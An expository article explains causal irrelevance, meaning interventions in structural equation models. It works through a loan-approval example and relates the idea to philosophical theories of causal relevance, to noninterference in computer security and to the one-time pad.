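# Causal irrelevance: when an input to a system has no effect on its output

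## Structural equations, interventions and backgrounds

An input to a system is causally irrelevant to the output when setting that input to any value from outside the system does not change the probabilities of the output. The computer scientist Judea Pearl used the term in his work on causal models, and since 2014 researchers in computer security and privacy have used it to state precisely the claim that a program does not use some piece of information.

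Suppose a lender's program approves or refuses loan applications, each of which records the applicant's group (such as sex or ethnic origin) and credit score. Whether the group affects the decision depends on how the program would decide if the group field held another value and the rest of the application stayed the same. Comparing approval rates can't settle this, because the groups may differ in their scores and the program may respond only to the scores. Searching the code for the group field can't settle it either, because a program can read a value and then multiply it by zero.

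Computer scientists would class this as a question about information flow. An information-flow property is a condition on whether a protected input can reach a visible output. Kozyri, Chong and Myers (2022), in *Expressing Information Flow Properties*, give the example of Alice, who does not want her coworkers to learn which groups she has joined on a social network. The property she needs is that changes in her memberships never change the advertisements her coworkers see. Suppose she joins a group for broccoli fans and her boss then sees an advertisement for broccoli. That run alone does not show a violation, because the boss might have seen the same advertisement anyway. Showing a violation requires at least two runs, one in which Alice joins and one in which she does not, that end with different advertisements. Cohen's 1976 definition of "strong dependency" was already based on this comparison,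 and Chong and Guo (2024), in *Language-Based Security*, treat it as essentially the modern definition.

Restricting access to protected data is not enough to stop a program from leaking it. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe a program that sets a public variable to 1 only if a secret number is odd. The program never copies the secret into the public variable, but anyone who reads the variable learns whether the secret is odd. Because information can flow indirectly like this, a definition of information flow has to consider how changing the input affects the output. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, proved that information flow is causal in the standard sense. Information flows from a protected input to a visible output exactly when the protected input can affect that output while the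 other inputs stay fixed.

### Equations and interventions

A structural equation model is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of others, together with probabilities for the variables that no equation explains. The unexplained variables are the background variables; many authors call them exogenous. A gas grill, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), makes a convenient first specimen. Its background variables are whether the gas is connected, where the knob stands (from 0 for off to 3 for high), whether somebody presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. Three equations do the rest:

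- Gas level := Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame := Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked := Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat in place, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done. The sign := has a direction, like an assignment in a programming language. The flame depends on the gas level, not the other way around, even though one could rearrange the equation on paper.

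One can solve these equations in order, each time using only values already known, so the values of the background variables determine all the others. In models with loops, they may not. *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025) gives a model of two variables that depend on each other. For certain coefficients, it has either no solution or infinitely many, depending on the value of an outside input. The work on programs and privacy avoids this problem by assuming no loops.

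An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. In Pearl's notation, do(Flame=1) replaces the flame's equation with Flame := 1, as if somebody had lit the grill by some other means and held the flame at low. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because nothing has happened to the knob or the supply. An intervention can affect whatever depends on the altered variable, but never that variable's causes.

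### Setting a value and observing it

Conditioning on a value, unlike intervening, restricts attention to the cases in which the variable has that value and leaves every equation unchanged. Forré and Mooij illustrate the difference with an old thermometer whose needle points up whenever the sun is up and down whenever the sun is down. Given that the needle points up, the probability that the sun is up is 1. If someone pushes the needle up or down by hand, that probability is 0.5 in their example, because the needle's position no longer depends on the sun and so gives no information about it.

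Programmers meet the same distinction when they use a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its variables. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, consider a program that counts how many survey participants report a genetic disease and adds random noise to the count. If a programmer pauses the program and sees that the third database entry is negative, they learn that the third participant submitted a negative answer. The programmer can also overwrite the entry with a positive one. This tends to raise the count, but it gives no reason to think that the third participant submitted a positive answer.

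The two operations also differ in when they are defined. If every applicant in a town belongs to group 0, a probability conditional on group 1 is undefined because there are no cases of group 1. The intervention do(X=1), where X is the entry for group, is still defined because one can put a 1 in the field and run the program. This matters for any guarantee about a program, since a rule might penalize a value that has not turned up yet.

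In practice, experimenters carry out interventions by randomising. When a coin flip decides which patients get a drug, it replaces the usual reasons why some people take it and others do not, such as education or health insurance. A difference in recovery between the two groups is then due to the drug, chance, or both.

Asking what an intervention would do is also different from asking what would have happened in a case already decided. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the main frameworks in the field, gives the example of a $10,000 prize for predicting a coin flip. A player says heads and loses. The effect of saying heads rather than tails is zero, because the chance of winning is one half with either call. Yet this player would have won this flip by saying tails. That last statement is a counterfactual, because it takes the actual result as given and describes how it could have been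 different. Causal irrelevance concerns only the chances of each output when the action is applied in every case.

### The system, its inputs and the person behind them

Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, model a decision system with one equation for each input and one for the output. For the lender, with G for the applicant's actual group and C for the applicant's actual credit score, the equations are:

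- X := G
- A := C
- O := s(X, A)

G and C are background variables. X is the value the program receives for the group, A is the value it receives for the score (in general, A is all the inputs other than X), s is the program, and O is its output. If the program draws random numbers, another background variable, R, supplies them, and the last equation becomes O := s(X, A, R).

The first equation, X := G, separates the attribute, which is a fact about the person, from the input, which is the value the system receives to represent that fact. If the application form is accurate, X and G never differ. The intervention do(X=1) replaces X := G with X := 1. The program then receives a form with a 1 in the group field, while the applicant and the score on the form stay the same.

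As Datta and colleagues observe, it is hard even to say what an intervention on a person's race would be, and it would probably also change the person's spouse, address and job. Any resulting change in the loan decision would reflect both the program's behaviour and a great deal of social history. The model rules out such interventions on formal grounds, because the attribute, G, has no equation to replace.

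A family example from Tschantz, Sen and Datta shows that an effect depends on which variable is changed. Ada and her son Byron take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect the survey's result by two routes, through her own answer and, because Byron inherits from her, through his. Her answer affects the result by only one route. In a simple version of the model, Byron's status copies Ada's, so their truthful answers always agree. But changing the answer Ada submits does not change Byron's. This is a fact about how the program takes in its data, and Tschantz and colleagues insist that it involves no hidden assumption that the two answers are statistically independent.

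The fact must still hold, and the modeller must put the boundary of the system in the right place. If the lender's software adjusts the credit score according to the group field before deciding, the adjustment is part of s, and A must stand for the score before the adjustment. Otherwise do(X=1) would leave out one of the ways the group field affects the decision.

Intervening on the input also isolates what the program does with the entry for group. Suppose that belonging to group 1 lowers people's incomes and, through their incomes, their credit scores. The intervention do(X=1) does not capture these effects, because it leaves C unchanged.

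### Backgrounds and their two readings

The equations alone yield one output for each setting of the background variables. Probabilities enter through the background, B, which assigns a probability to every such setting. Write u for one setting and O(u) for the output that the equations give for it. Then

Pr[O=o | B] = the sum of B(u) over every u for which O(u) = o.

To find the probability of output o, we run the program on every possible applicant and add up the probabilities of those who get o. The probability under an intervention, Pr[O=o | do(X=x), B], comes from the same sum with X := x in place of X := G. The weights B(u) do not change, because Datta and colleagues explicitly assume that the probabilities of the background variables do not depend on which equations are in force. This assumption is easy to accept for an intervention on one field of a form, but it would be less safe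 for a lasting change of policy, since people who hear of a new lending rule may change their minds about applying.

B can be any joint distribution, so group and score may be statistically dependent in it, and the model does not explain why. Forré and Mooij instead require the random background variables to be independent of one another. A modeller who follows them has to account for the dependence between group and score inside the model, for instance by adding a common cause of both. The choice makes no difference for interventions on X and A, because these act after the attributes have been entered on a form.

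Datta and colleagues distinguish two readings of B. It can describe a population, in which case its probabilities are frequencies, or it can describe what some observer knows, in which case they are credences, that is, degrees of belief. The arithmetic is the same, but each operation means something different:

| | B as a population | B as an observer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | how often something occurs | how sure the observer is |
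| Conditioning | looking at a smaller population | learning a fact and revising beliefs |
| Association | two things occurring together | one thing being evidence of another |

On the population reading, the probability of approval given group 1 is the share of group 1's applicants whom the lender approves. On the knowledge reading, it is how confident an observer should be that a particular applicant got the loan after learning that the applicant is in group 1. A regulator checking how the lender treats the public will want frequencies, while someone worried about what a stranger could infer from a refusal letter will want credences.

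The knowledge reading also requires the observer to know the equations, because without them the observer cannot get from beliefs about applicants to beliefs about decisions. Datta and colleagues therefore assume an adversary who knows the program completely, as cryptographers usually do. This assumption rules out one way of leaking information, even though it sounds like the worst case. An observer who is unsure how the program works can learn about it from its outputs, then use that knowledge to learn about people. Many results about leakage do not carry over to such an observer.

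### The lending example

A small example with definite numbers will serve to test the definitions. The group X is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the credit score A is high, middle or low. Every form is accurate, so the entries match the attributes. The chances of each score are:

| Credit score A | In group 0 | In group 1 | Among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
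| Low | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

A pool of 800 applicants, 400 from each group, illustrates the table. In group 0, 200 have high scores, 100 middle and 100 low. In group 1, 100 have high scores, 100 middle and 200 low. Adding the two groups gives the last column. For example, 300 of the 800 applicants have high scores, which is 3/8.

Conditioning on X=1 and intervening to set X=1 give different shares of high scores. Conditioning leaves only the 400 applicants in group 1, of whom 1/4 have high scores. The intervention do(X=1) keeps all 800 applicants and sets the group field on every form to 1. This doesn't change anyone's score, so the share with high scores is still 3/8.

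The lender is considering three rules, and each of them could take the place of s:

| Rule | Approves in group 0 | Approves in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | high scores | high scores |
| Lower-cutoff | high scores | high and middle scores |
| Reversed | high scores | low scores |

No sensible lender would adopt the reversed rule, but it is a good test case. All three rules are deterministic, so X and A together fix the decision, and the only randomness in the example is in who applies.

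## What causal irrelevance says

Following Pearl, Datta and colleagues define causal irrelevance with a single equation. In a system with inputs X and A and output O = s(X, A), the input X is causally irrelevant to O for the background B if, for all values x1 and x2 of X and every output o,

Pr[O=o | do(X=x1), B] = Pr[O=o | do(X=x2), B].

Each side is the probability of output o when somebody outside the system chooses the value of X. The two sides differ only in the value chosen.

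Datta and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that randomly assigns one of two treatments to each member of a population. In the lender's case, the treatment is the value in the group field. The lender could randomly choose 400 of the 800 applications, enter 0 in their group field and 1 in that of the other 400, and run the program on all of them. If the group field is causally irrelevant, the expected number of approvals is the same in both sets. The actual numbers may differ a little, because chance decides which applicants land in which set.

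### Two lending rules

To find the probability of an output under an intervention, take each credit score's share of the applicants, multiply it by the chance that the program gives that output for that score with x in the group field, and add up the results:

Pr[O=o | do(X=x), B] = the sum, over every score a, of Pr[A=a | B] × Pr[s(x, a)=o].

Because the intervention does not change the scores, the shares Pr[A=a | B] are, for every x, the same as those among all applicants (3/8 high, 1/4 middle and 3/8 low).

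The group-blind rule approves applicants with high scores, whatever the group field contains. It approves 300 of the 800 applicants under do(X=0) and the same 300 under do(X=1), so the probability of approval is 3/8 and the probability of refusal is 5/8 in both cases. The group field is therefore causally irrelevant to this rule's decision.

The lower-cutoff rule also approves 3/8 of applicants under do(X=0). Under do(X=1), it approves the 300 applicants with high scores and the 200 with middle scores, or 5/8 of the 800. The group entry therefore has an effect. Half of the 200 extra approvals go to people who belong to group 0, whom the lender would refuse if their forms were accurate. The program approves them because their group entry is set to 1.

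In the shuffling experiment, the group-blind rule would approve about 150 applications in each pile. The lower-cutoff rule would approve about 150 in the pile marked 0 and about 250 in the pile marked 1.

### All pairs of values and every output

The lender's form has only two group codes, so there is one pair to compare. Suppose it had five, and the program treated four of them alike but refused everyone with the fifth. Comparing two of the first four would miss this, so the definition covers all pairs. In practice, comparing one code with each of the other four is enough to cover all ten pairs, because if those four each give the same output probabilities as the first, they also match one another.

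The possible values should include a blank if the form allows one. Otherwise the program could refuse everyone who leaves the group field blank, and the group entry would still count as irrelevant. The same issue arises in differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. Tschantz and colleagues note that the possible data points must include an empty one, to represent a person who decides not to take part.

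The equation must also hold for every output. If the program can only approve or refuse, equal chances of approval guarantee equal chances of refusal. But suppose it can also refer an application to a clerk. It approves all high scores and refuses all low ones, but it refuses middle scores when the group entry is 0 and refers them when it is 1. The chance of approval is 3/8 either way, while the chance of referral rises from 0 to 1/4. The group entry is therefore not causally irrelevant to the output, although it has no effect on the chance of approval.

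Equal average outputs don't establish causal irrelevance either. A program that sets interest rates might charge everyone 6% when the group field is set to 0, but charge 4% for high scores, 6% for middle scores and 8% for low scores when it is set to 1. Because high and low scores are equally common, the average rate is 6% under both interventions, but the probability of paying 8% is 0 when the field is set to 0 and 3/8 when it is set to 1.

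### The background, and values nobody has

The definition names B because both probabilities are averages over the other inputs. The lower-cutoff rule treats the two groups differently only at middle scores. In a town where nobody has a middle score, it would approve the same people under do(X=0) and do(X=1), so the group entry would be irrelevant for that town. If B instead represents an observer's knowledge, irrelevance means that the observer would be equally confident of each output whichever value somebody entered in the field.

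The definition of causal irrelevance includes values of X that never occur in the population, since do(X=x) is defined for them too. Tschantz and colleagues concede that an algorithm's behaviour on data that never occurs may matter little in practice, but point out that experiments regularly create situations that might never arise naturally.

This wide coverage applies only to X. A credit score that no applicant has gets zero weight in the sum, so the program can treat it in any way without affecting the result.

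### Effects, and holding other variables fixed

Often the question is whether X matters once something else is held fixed. Bonet (2013), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, puts it as "Given that (variable) Z is fixed, would changing X alter Y?" The variable Z is called the context. X is irrelevant to O once we hold Z at z if, for all x1, x2 and o,

Pr[O=o | do(X=x1, Z=z), B] = Pr[O=o | do(X=x2, Z=z), B].

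X is irrelevant to O given Z if this is true for every value z.

Tschantz and colleagues, in their 2014 work on information flow experiments, define an effect as the opposite of causal irrelevance. X has an effect on Y given Z := z if some two values of X give different distributions of Y while Z stays set to z. One such pair is enough to establish an effect, whereas irrelevance is a claim about all pairs. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) uses the definition without a context, which it takes from Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022).

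For the lower-cutoff rule, the credit score can serve as the context:

| Credit score | Chance of approval under do(X=0) | Chance of approval under do(X=1) |
|---|---|---|
| Held at high | 1 | 1 |
| Held at middle | 0 | 1 |
| Held at low | 0 | 0 |
| Not held | 3/8 | 5/8 |

The group entry is irrelevant when we hold the score at high or low, but it has an effect when we hold the score at middle. The overall difference between 3/8 and 5/8 is 1/4, the share of applicants with middle scores.

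Holding a variable fixed can also remove an effect. On the gas grill, the gas level affects how well the meat cooks if somebody presses the igniter and there is meat on the grill. If we hold the flame at low by some other means, the gas level no longer matters, because it affects the meat only through the flame.

The context has to be set, not just observed. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes irrelevance given Z as holding Z fixed, but its formula conditions on Z=z. Setting Z and conditioning on it can give different results. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have savings. The program shortlists an application if its group entry is 1 or the applicant has savings, and then approves every shortlisted applicant who has savings. If we put every application on the shortlist, the program approves half of them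 whatever the group entry is, so the entry is irrelevant.

Now suppose we don't fix who is on the shortlist, and look only at the applications that reach it. Under do(X=0), only people with savings reach the shortlist, and the program approves all of them. Under do(X=1), everybody reaches it, and the program approves half. The approval rates differ because the group entry changes who is on the shortlist. If everybody's place on the shortlist is fixed, the group entry has no effect on anyone's decision.

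### Changing X and finding X

David Galles and Judea Pearl introduced this notion of irrelevance in *Axioms of Causal Relevance*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in December 1997. The issue opened with an editorial co-written by Pearl, "The Relevance of Relevance" (dblp, *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 97*). The philosophers Patrick Suppes and Wesley Salmon had earlier tried to explain causal relevance in terms of probability. Galles and Pearl instead based it on interventions in structural equation models.

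X is causally irrelevant to Y if "changing X will not affect Y" while Z stays constant. Informational irrelevance means that "finding X will not alter our belief in Y" once we know Z. For example, a thermometer's needle is causally irrelevant to the sun because moving the needle does not affect the sun, but we can still learn about the sun by reading it.

Causal irrelevance also has a direction. The needle is causally irrelevant to the sun, even though the sun affects the needle. Informational irrelevance, however, is symmetric, meaning that if learning X does not change our belief in Y, learning Y does not change our belief in X.

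Galles and Pearl studied rules for deriving some statements of irrelevance from others. *The Logic of Structure-Based Counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013), a chapter of Pearl's book *Causality*, also presents such rules and describes how to use graphs to check claims of relevance.

### Individuals whose outcomes would change

Causal irrelevance compares distributions, so a causally irrelevant X can still change the outcome for particular individuals. Tschantz and colleagues consider a drug trial in mice where the outcome is whether each mouse survives for a week. If each mouse's response is deterministic, there are only four kinds of mouse: those that live either way, those that die either way, those that die only if treated, and those that live only if treated.

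Let d be the share of mice that die with or without the drug, q the share that die only if treated, and r the share that live only if treated. If every mouse gets the drug, the death rate is d + q. If none does, it is d + r. The drug is therefore causally irrelevant to survival exactly when q = r. This holds when both shares are zero and the drug does nothing, but also when both are one half and the drug determines whether each mouse lives. In the second case, 50 of 100 mice would die if all were treated, and the other 50 would die if none were. The lender's reversed rule is a similar case.

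The reverse inference is valid. If the death rates under the two interventions differ, the drug must change the outcome for at least one mouse.

Galles and Pearl also defined a deterministic version of irrelevance, which does apply to individuals. In Bonet's form, Y must have the same value whatever value we set X to. This must hold in every state of the background variables, whatever value Z is held at, and whatever other variables we also hold fixed. The drug fails this test if it affects even one mouse. Some papers, such as *Agent Incentives* (2021), call this stricter condition simply "causal irrelevance", so two papers can use the same term for different properties.

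The deterministic version can be too strict for a program that uses random numbers. Suppose the lender's program flips a fair coin for each application and approves it if the result, 0 or 1, matches the group entry. Every applicant has a one-half chance of approval with either entry, so no applicant has a reason to prefer one before the flip. Yet for any particular flip, changing the entry would reverse the decision, so the entry is relevant in the deterministic sense.

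*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) uses measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability, to distinguish the two situations. Roughly, an effect of X is active if it appears when we intervene on X alone, and dormant if it appears only when we also fix other variables. In the example where the drug decides every mouse's fate, its effect is dormant because it appears only once we fix which kind of mouse gets the drug.

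*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) points out that whether an input has a dormant effect or no effect can depend on which other variables the model includes. If the model has no variable for the kind of mouse, the kind can't be held fixed, and the same drug has no effect in that model.

### Outputs outside the comparison

An input X that is irrelevant to one output may still affect another. The 2014 model of Tschantz and colleagues has separate channels for outputs that untrusted users can see and outputs that they cannot, and it restricts only the visible ones. A channel can be as small as the space for an advertisement on a web page. In the lender example, the group entry could be irrelevant to the decision, but the decision letter could carry a reference number ending in the applicant's group code. Anyone who saw the letter would then learn which group was entered on the form.

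Outputs that the same person can see should also be treated as one combined output, because an input can be irrelevant to each output separately but still affect them jointly. Suppose the program flips a fair coin and prints the result, 0 or 1, on the letter. On the envelope it prints 0 if the coin matches the group entry and 1 if it does not. Each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the group entry is, so the entry is irrelevant to each digit. But a person who sees both digits can work out the entry. Tschantz and colleagues treat the whole sequence of visible outputs, from the first moment to the last, as the response.

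## One background or every background: the link to noninterference

Causal irrelevance holds for one background at a time, and the same program can have no effect in one town and a large effect in the next. This happens because the overall effect is a weighted average. For each credit score a, let D(a) be the chance of approval with 1 in the group field minus the chance with 0 there. The effect of the group entry on approval (the probability under do(X=1) minus the probability under do(X=0)) is then

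the sum, over every score a, of Pr[A=a | B] × D(a).

The program alone determines D, and the background supplies the weights. The table gives D for the lender's three rules, followed by the overall effect in three pools of applicants. The heading for each pool lists its shares of high, middle and low scores.

| Rule | D(high) | D(middle) | D(low) | Effect at 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | Effect at 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Effect at 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
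|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower-cutoff | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Reversed | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |

The shares 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8 come from the lender's 800 applicants. In the pool with no middle scores, all three rules approve half of the applications whatever the group field contains, so counting approvals there would not reveal any difference between the rules.

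### Absence and cancellation

The effect of the lower-cutoff rule equals the share of applicants with middle scores, so it is 1/100 in a town where one applicant in a hundred has a middle score, and 0 in a town where nobody does. A larger sample from the second town would not help an auditor detect the rule's use of the group field, because the effect there really is zero. But the first person with a middle score to move there and apply would get a decision that depends on the group field.

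The reversed rule's effects on individual applicants cancel out. The lender's pool of 800 applicants has 300 with high scores and 300 with low ones, so the rule approves 3/8 of the pool under either intervention, and the group entry is causally irrelevant. Yet the outcome depends on the entry for 600 of the applicants. The 300 with high scores get a loan only if the entry is 0, and the 300 with low scores get one only if it is 1. The rule refuses the remaining 200 either way.

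If the shares of high, middle and low scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the probability of approval is 1/2 under do(X=0) and 1/4 under do(X=1). Group 0 has these shares, so the rule approves 200 of its 400 applicants with the entry at 0 and 100 with it at 1. Of the 400 applicants in group 1, it approves 100 with the entry at 0 and 200 with it at 1. The two effects are equal and opposite, so they cancel when the lender combines the groups.

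Cancellation requires an exact balance. With 301 high scores and 299 low ones, the approval rates would be 301/800 and 299/800, and the group entry would no longer be irrelevant. An untuned program would rarely produce such a balance by chance, but a lender ordered to keep the two rates equal could choose its cutoffs to produce one. Cancellation also requires D to be positive at some scores and negative at others. If a 1 in the group field never lowers anyone's chance of approval, only absence can hide its effect on approval.

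Evidence of an effect carries over better than evidence of irrelevance. If the group entry had no effect at any score, its average effect would be zero in every background, so an effect in any one background proves that the entry matters at some score.

### Must a cause act alike in every context?

Philosophers have disagreed about how to describe a factor whose effect varies like this. Nancy Cartwright, Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober held that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context, a requirement known as context-unanimity. A context fixes the other factors that matter. Hitchcock's *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* (1993) sets out Eells's version, in which a factor is positive for an outcome if it raises the probability in every context, negative if it lowers it in every context, neutral if it makes no difference in any, and mixed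 otherwise. John Dupré objected that context-unanimity is too strict. If a rare gene made smoking protect its carriers against lung cancer, he argued, we would still say that smoking causes lung cancer. He preferred to judge a factor by its average effect in a population. Brian Skyrms proposed an intermediate requirement, that a cause must raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none.

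On Eells's scheme, a 1 in the group field is a mixed factor for approval under both the lower-cutoff rule and the reversed rule. Skyrms's condition makes it a cause of approval under the lower-cutoff rule only. Averaged over the lender's pool, it also causes approval under the lower-cutoff rule but makes no difference under the reversed rule. Eells defended his scheme partly by arguing that its categories convey more about the underlying probabilities. Hitchcock goes further and argues that causal claims convey information about the whole function that gives the outcome's probability for each value of the cause. The lender's case could be described this way by reporting D at every score, which would leave little to dispute.

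The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a cause. For the claim that a factor does not matter, Eells's "neutral" is a stricter standard than a zero average. Even by that standard, a context should not hold fixed anything that the factor itself changes. As Hitchcock points out, if smoking causes cancer only by depositing pollutants in the lungs, it will seem to make no difference once we hold the pollutants fixed.

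### Noninterference

Computer security has its own version of the strict standard. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* for machines that several people share, and called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

In their model, users give commands that change the state of the machine, and what each user sees depends on that state. A history is a list of commands, each with the name of the user who gave it. To check whether a group interferes with some user, we delete all the group's commands from a history and run the machine on what remains. The group does not interfere if, for every possible history, the user sees the same thing after the shortened history as after the full one.

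We can also limit the test to certain commands. Suppose Carol opens a file, Ann prints it, Ann deletes it, and Dan tries to open it. To find out whether Ann and Bob can interfere with Dan by opening and deleting files, we remove Ann's deletion. We keep her printing, because it isn't one of the commands being tested, and Carol's opening of the file, because she isn't in the group. If Dan then sees something different, the group interferes with him. Goguen and Meseguer describe an extreme case, in which the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting a file do not interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at the start, the machine will always report to that user that it doesn't exist, whatever anyone has done with those commands.

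Tschantz and colleagues (2014) change the protected inputs instead of deleting them. They require that any two input sequences that differ only in the protected inputs produce the same visible outputs. The two conditions are equivalent. If deleting the protected inputs never changes what a user sees, then two sequences that differ only in those inputs must look the same to that user, because each looks the same as the shortened sequence left after deletion. Conversely, a sequence and its shortened form differ only in protected inputs, so the 2014 condition requires them to produce the same visible outputs.

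Datta and colleagues reduce the definition to a single equation for a program that runs once. The program s has noninterference for X if, for all values x1 and x2 of X and every value a of the other inputs,

s(x1, a) = s(x2, a).

The group-blind rule passes this test. The lower-cutoff rule fails at middle scores, and the reversed rule fails at high and low ones. The equation contains no background and no probabilities, so the lender could check it before receiving any applications.

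Goguen and Meseguer had much larger systems in mind than a lending program, including ones in which people do part of the work by hand. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked, noninterference became a successful formal basis for military multilevel security, which keeps classified information from users without the clearance to see it. They also said their approach did not deal with people who use logic or statistics to work out forbidden information from information they are allowed to have.

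### Why noninterference amounts to irrelevance in every background

Datta and colleagues prove that a program with noninterference for X has causal irrelevance for X in every background. Take any background and pick one applicant from it, with score a and group entry x'. If nobody intervenes, the program outputs s(x', a). Under do(X=x), it outputs s(x, a), which is the same by noninterference. The intervention therefore changes nobody's output, and adding up the probabilities of the applicants who get output o gives the same total as before:

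Pr[O=o | do(X=x), B] = Pr[O=o | B].

Since x does not appear on the right, the left side must be the same for every x, and that is causal irrelevance.

This equation is stronger than causal irrelevance because it also requires the output under an intervention to match the output when everyone's form is left unchanged. The reversed rule fails this requirement in the lender's pool. With accurate forms, it approves the 200 high scorers in group 0 and the 200 low scorers in group 1, half of all applicants. Setting every group entry to 0 lowers the share approved to 3/8, and so does setting every entry to 1.

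Conversely, if X is causally irrelevant in every background, the program has noninterference. Suppose noninterference fails. Then s(x1, a) and s(x2, a) differ for some score a and some values x1 and x2 of X. In a background where every applicant has score a, the program outputs s(x1, a) with probability 1 under do(X=x1) and with probability 0 under do(X=x2), so X is not irrelevant in that background. For the reversed rule, one such background is a town where everyone has a high score, because the rule approves everyone there when the entry is 0 and no one when it is 1.

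The background can be less extreme. Suppose s(x1, a) and s(x2, a) differ, and a share p of applicants have score a. Then the probability of the output s(x1, a) is at least p under do(X=x1) and at most 1 − p under do(X=x2). When p is more than one half, these two probabilities can't be equal. So if a deterministic program treats x1 and x2 differently at some score, changing X changes the distribution of outputs in every background where most applicants have that score.

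The proof shows that to cover every background, it is enough to check one background for each setting of the other inputs. For the lender, that means one check with everyone at high, one at middle and one at low. The number of settings grows quickly with the number of inputs. A form with twenty other yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 settings, which is one reason to look for a proof in the program's code instead of trying them all.

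Noninterference can also be stricter than a particular user needs. A program that treats the groups differently only at a score the credit bureau never issues violates noninterference, even though the difference could never affect an applicant. We can fix this by restricting the equation to the scores that can occur. The same proof then shows that the restricted equation is equivalent to irrelevance in every background made up of those scores. Someone reviewing last year's decisions may need to consider only last year's background, but approving a program for use in other towns requires considering all the scores that might occur there.

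### Interference as an effect with the other inputs fixed

Tschantz and colleagues' 2014 theorem applies to systems that use random numbers and run over time. In such systems, noninterference requires the probabilities of the visible outputs to stay the same when only the protected inputs change. The theorem translates this requirement into a structural equation model with separate variables for the protected input, the other input and the visible output at each moment. The equation for each output may use all the inputs up to that moment, so the model can represent a website that stores a search today and uses it to choose an advertisement next week.

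By the theorem, the system has interference exactly when the protected inputs affect the visible outputs with the other inputs held at at least one sequence. Noninterference therefore requires that the protected inputs have no effect at any sequence. If an experimenter tests the reversed rule with the score held at middle, the group entry will have no effect, but it could still have one at other scores.

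Earlier work had also linked causation to information flow. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean developed a security model based on flow and found the causal factors very tricky to treat properly. According to Tschantz and colleagues, the earlier work used causation to deal with awkward cases in definitions based on information theory, and McLean took only the order of events in time as evidence about causes. The theorem of Tschantz and colleagues connects a standard definition of noninterference to Pearl's standard definition of an effect, so methods for finding effects can also find interference.

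Fixing the other inputs is often impractical. A researcher studying how Google chooses advertisements can change what a test user does, but can't hold every advertiser's behaviour fixed. Tschantz and colleagues therefore suggest treating Google and its advertisers as one combined system. What the advertisers send to Google is then internal to the system, so it doesn't have to stay fixed.

Suppose Google passes a user's sex to an advertiser, the advertiser offers more money to reach women, and Google chooses advertisements by price alone. If the advertiser's offers are held fixed, the user's sex has no effect on which advertisements Google shows, so Google by itself has noninterference from sex to advertisements. In the combined system, the offers depend on the user's sex, so the advertisements do too. Noninterference in one part of a system therefore does not guarantee it for the whole. An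 experiment on the combined system can show that women and men get different advertisements because of their sex, but it can't show which company is responsible.

### Programs that use random numbers

For a deterministic program, irrelevance in every background, noninterference and the deterministic version of irrelevance that Galles and Pearl defined all come to the same thing. They come apart when a program uses random numbers. Let R stand for those numbers, so that the output is s(X, A, R). The conditions then differ in what each comparison holds fixed:

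| Condition | What the comparison holds fixed | What must stay the same when X changes |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance in every background B | the distribution of A, with R fresh | the output's probabilities |
| Noninterference | the value of A | the output's probabilities |
| Deterministic irrelevance | the values of both A and R | the output itself |

Bonet's form of the deterministic version holds R fixed because R is one of the unexplained variables. The one-time pad fails this condition but meets the others.

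The one-time pad is a method of encryption that combines each binary digit of a message with a digit of a random key. It uses an operation called exclusive or (xor), which gives 0 if the two digits are the same and 1 if they differ. For a message X of one digit and a key R of one digit, the equation is O := X xor R. If the key is a fair coin flip, the output is 0 or 1 with probability one half each, under both do(X=0) and do(X=1). There are no other inputs, so this satisfies noninterference, and the message is irrelevant to the output in every background that leaves the key random. But if we hold the key fixed, changing the message always changes the output, because the output equals the message when the key is 0 and is the opposite of the message when the key is 1.

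The same reasoning applies to longer messages. With the key 0110, the message 1010 becomes 1100. With the key 1111, the message 0011 also becomes 1100. For every four-digit message, exactly one of the sixteen possible keys produces 1100, so the probability of seeing 1100 is 1/16 whatever the message is.

The output of an encryption scheme must depend on the message when the key is held fixed, because otherwise the recipient, who has the key, could not recover the message. Deterministic irrelevance rules out this dependence, so it is the wrong requirement for encryption. The output needs to be independent of the message only for people who lack the key.

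### Why the randomness must be fresh

The result depends on the key being random. Datta and colleagues call R fresh if its probabilities stay the same whatever we learn about the rest of the background. If B describes a population, R is fresh when it is independent of everything else about the applicants. If B describes an observer's knowledge, R is fresh when the observer knows nothing about it except how the program generates it. Their proof that noninterference implies irrelevance in a randomised program uses freshness in one step. This step replaces the chance of output o among applicants with score a by the chance of o when the program runs on score a with an ordinary draw of R.

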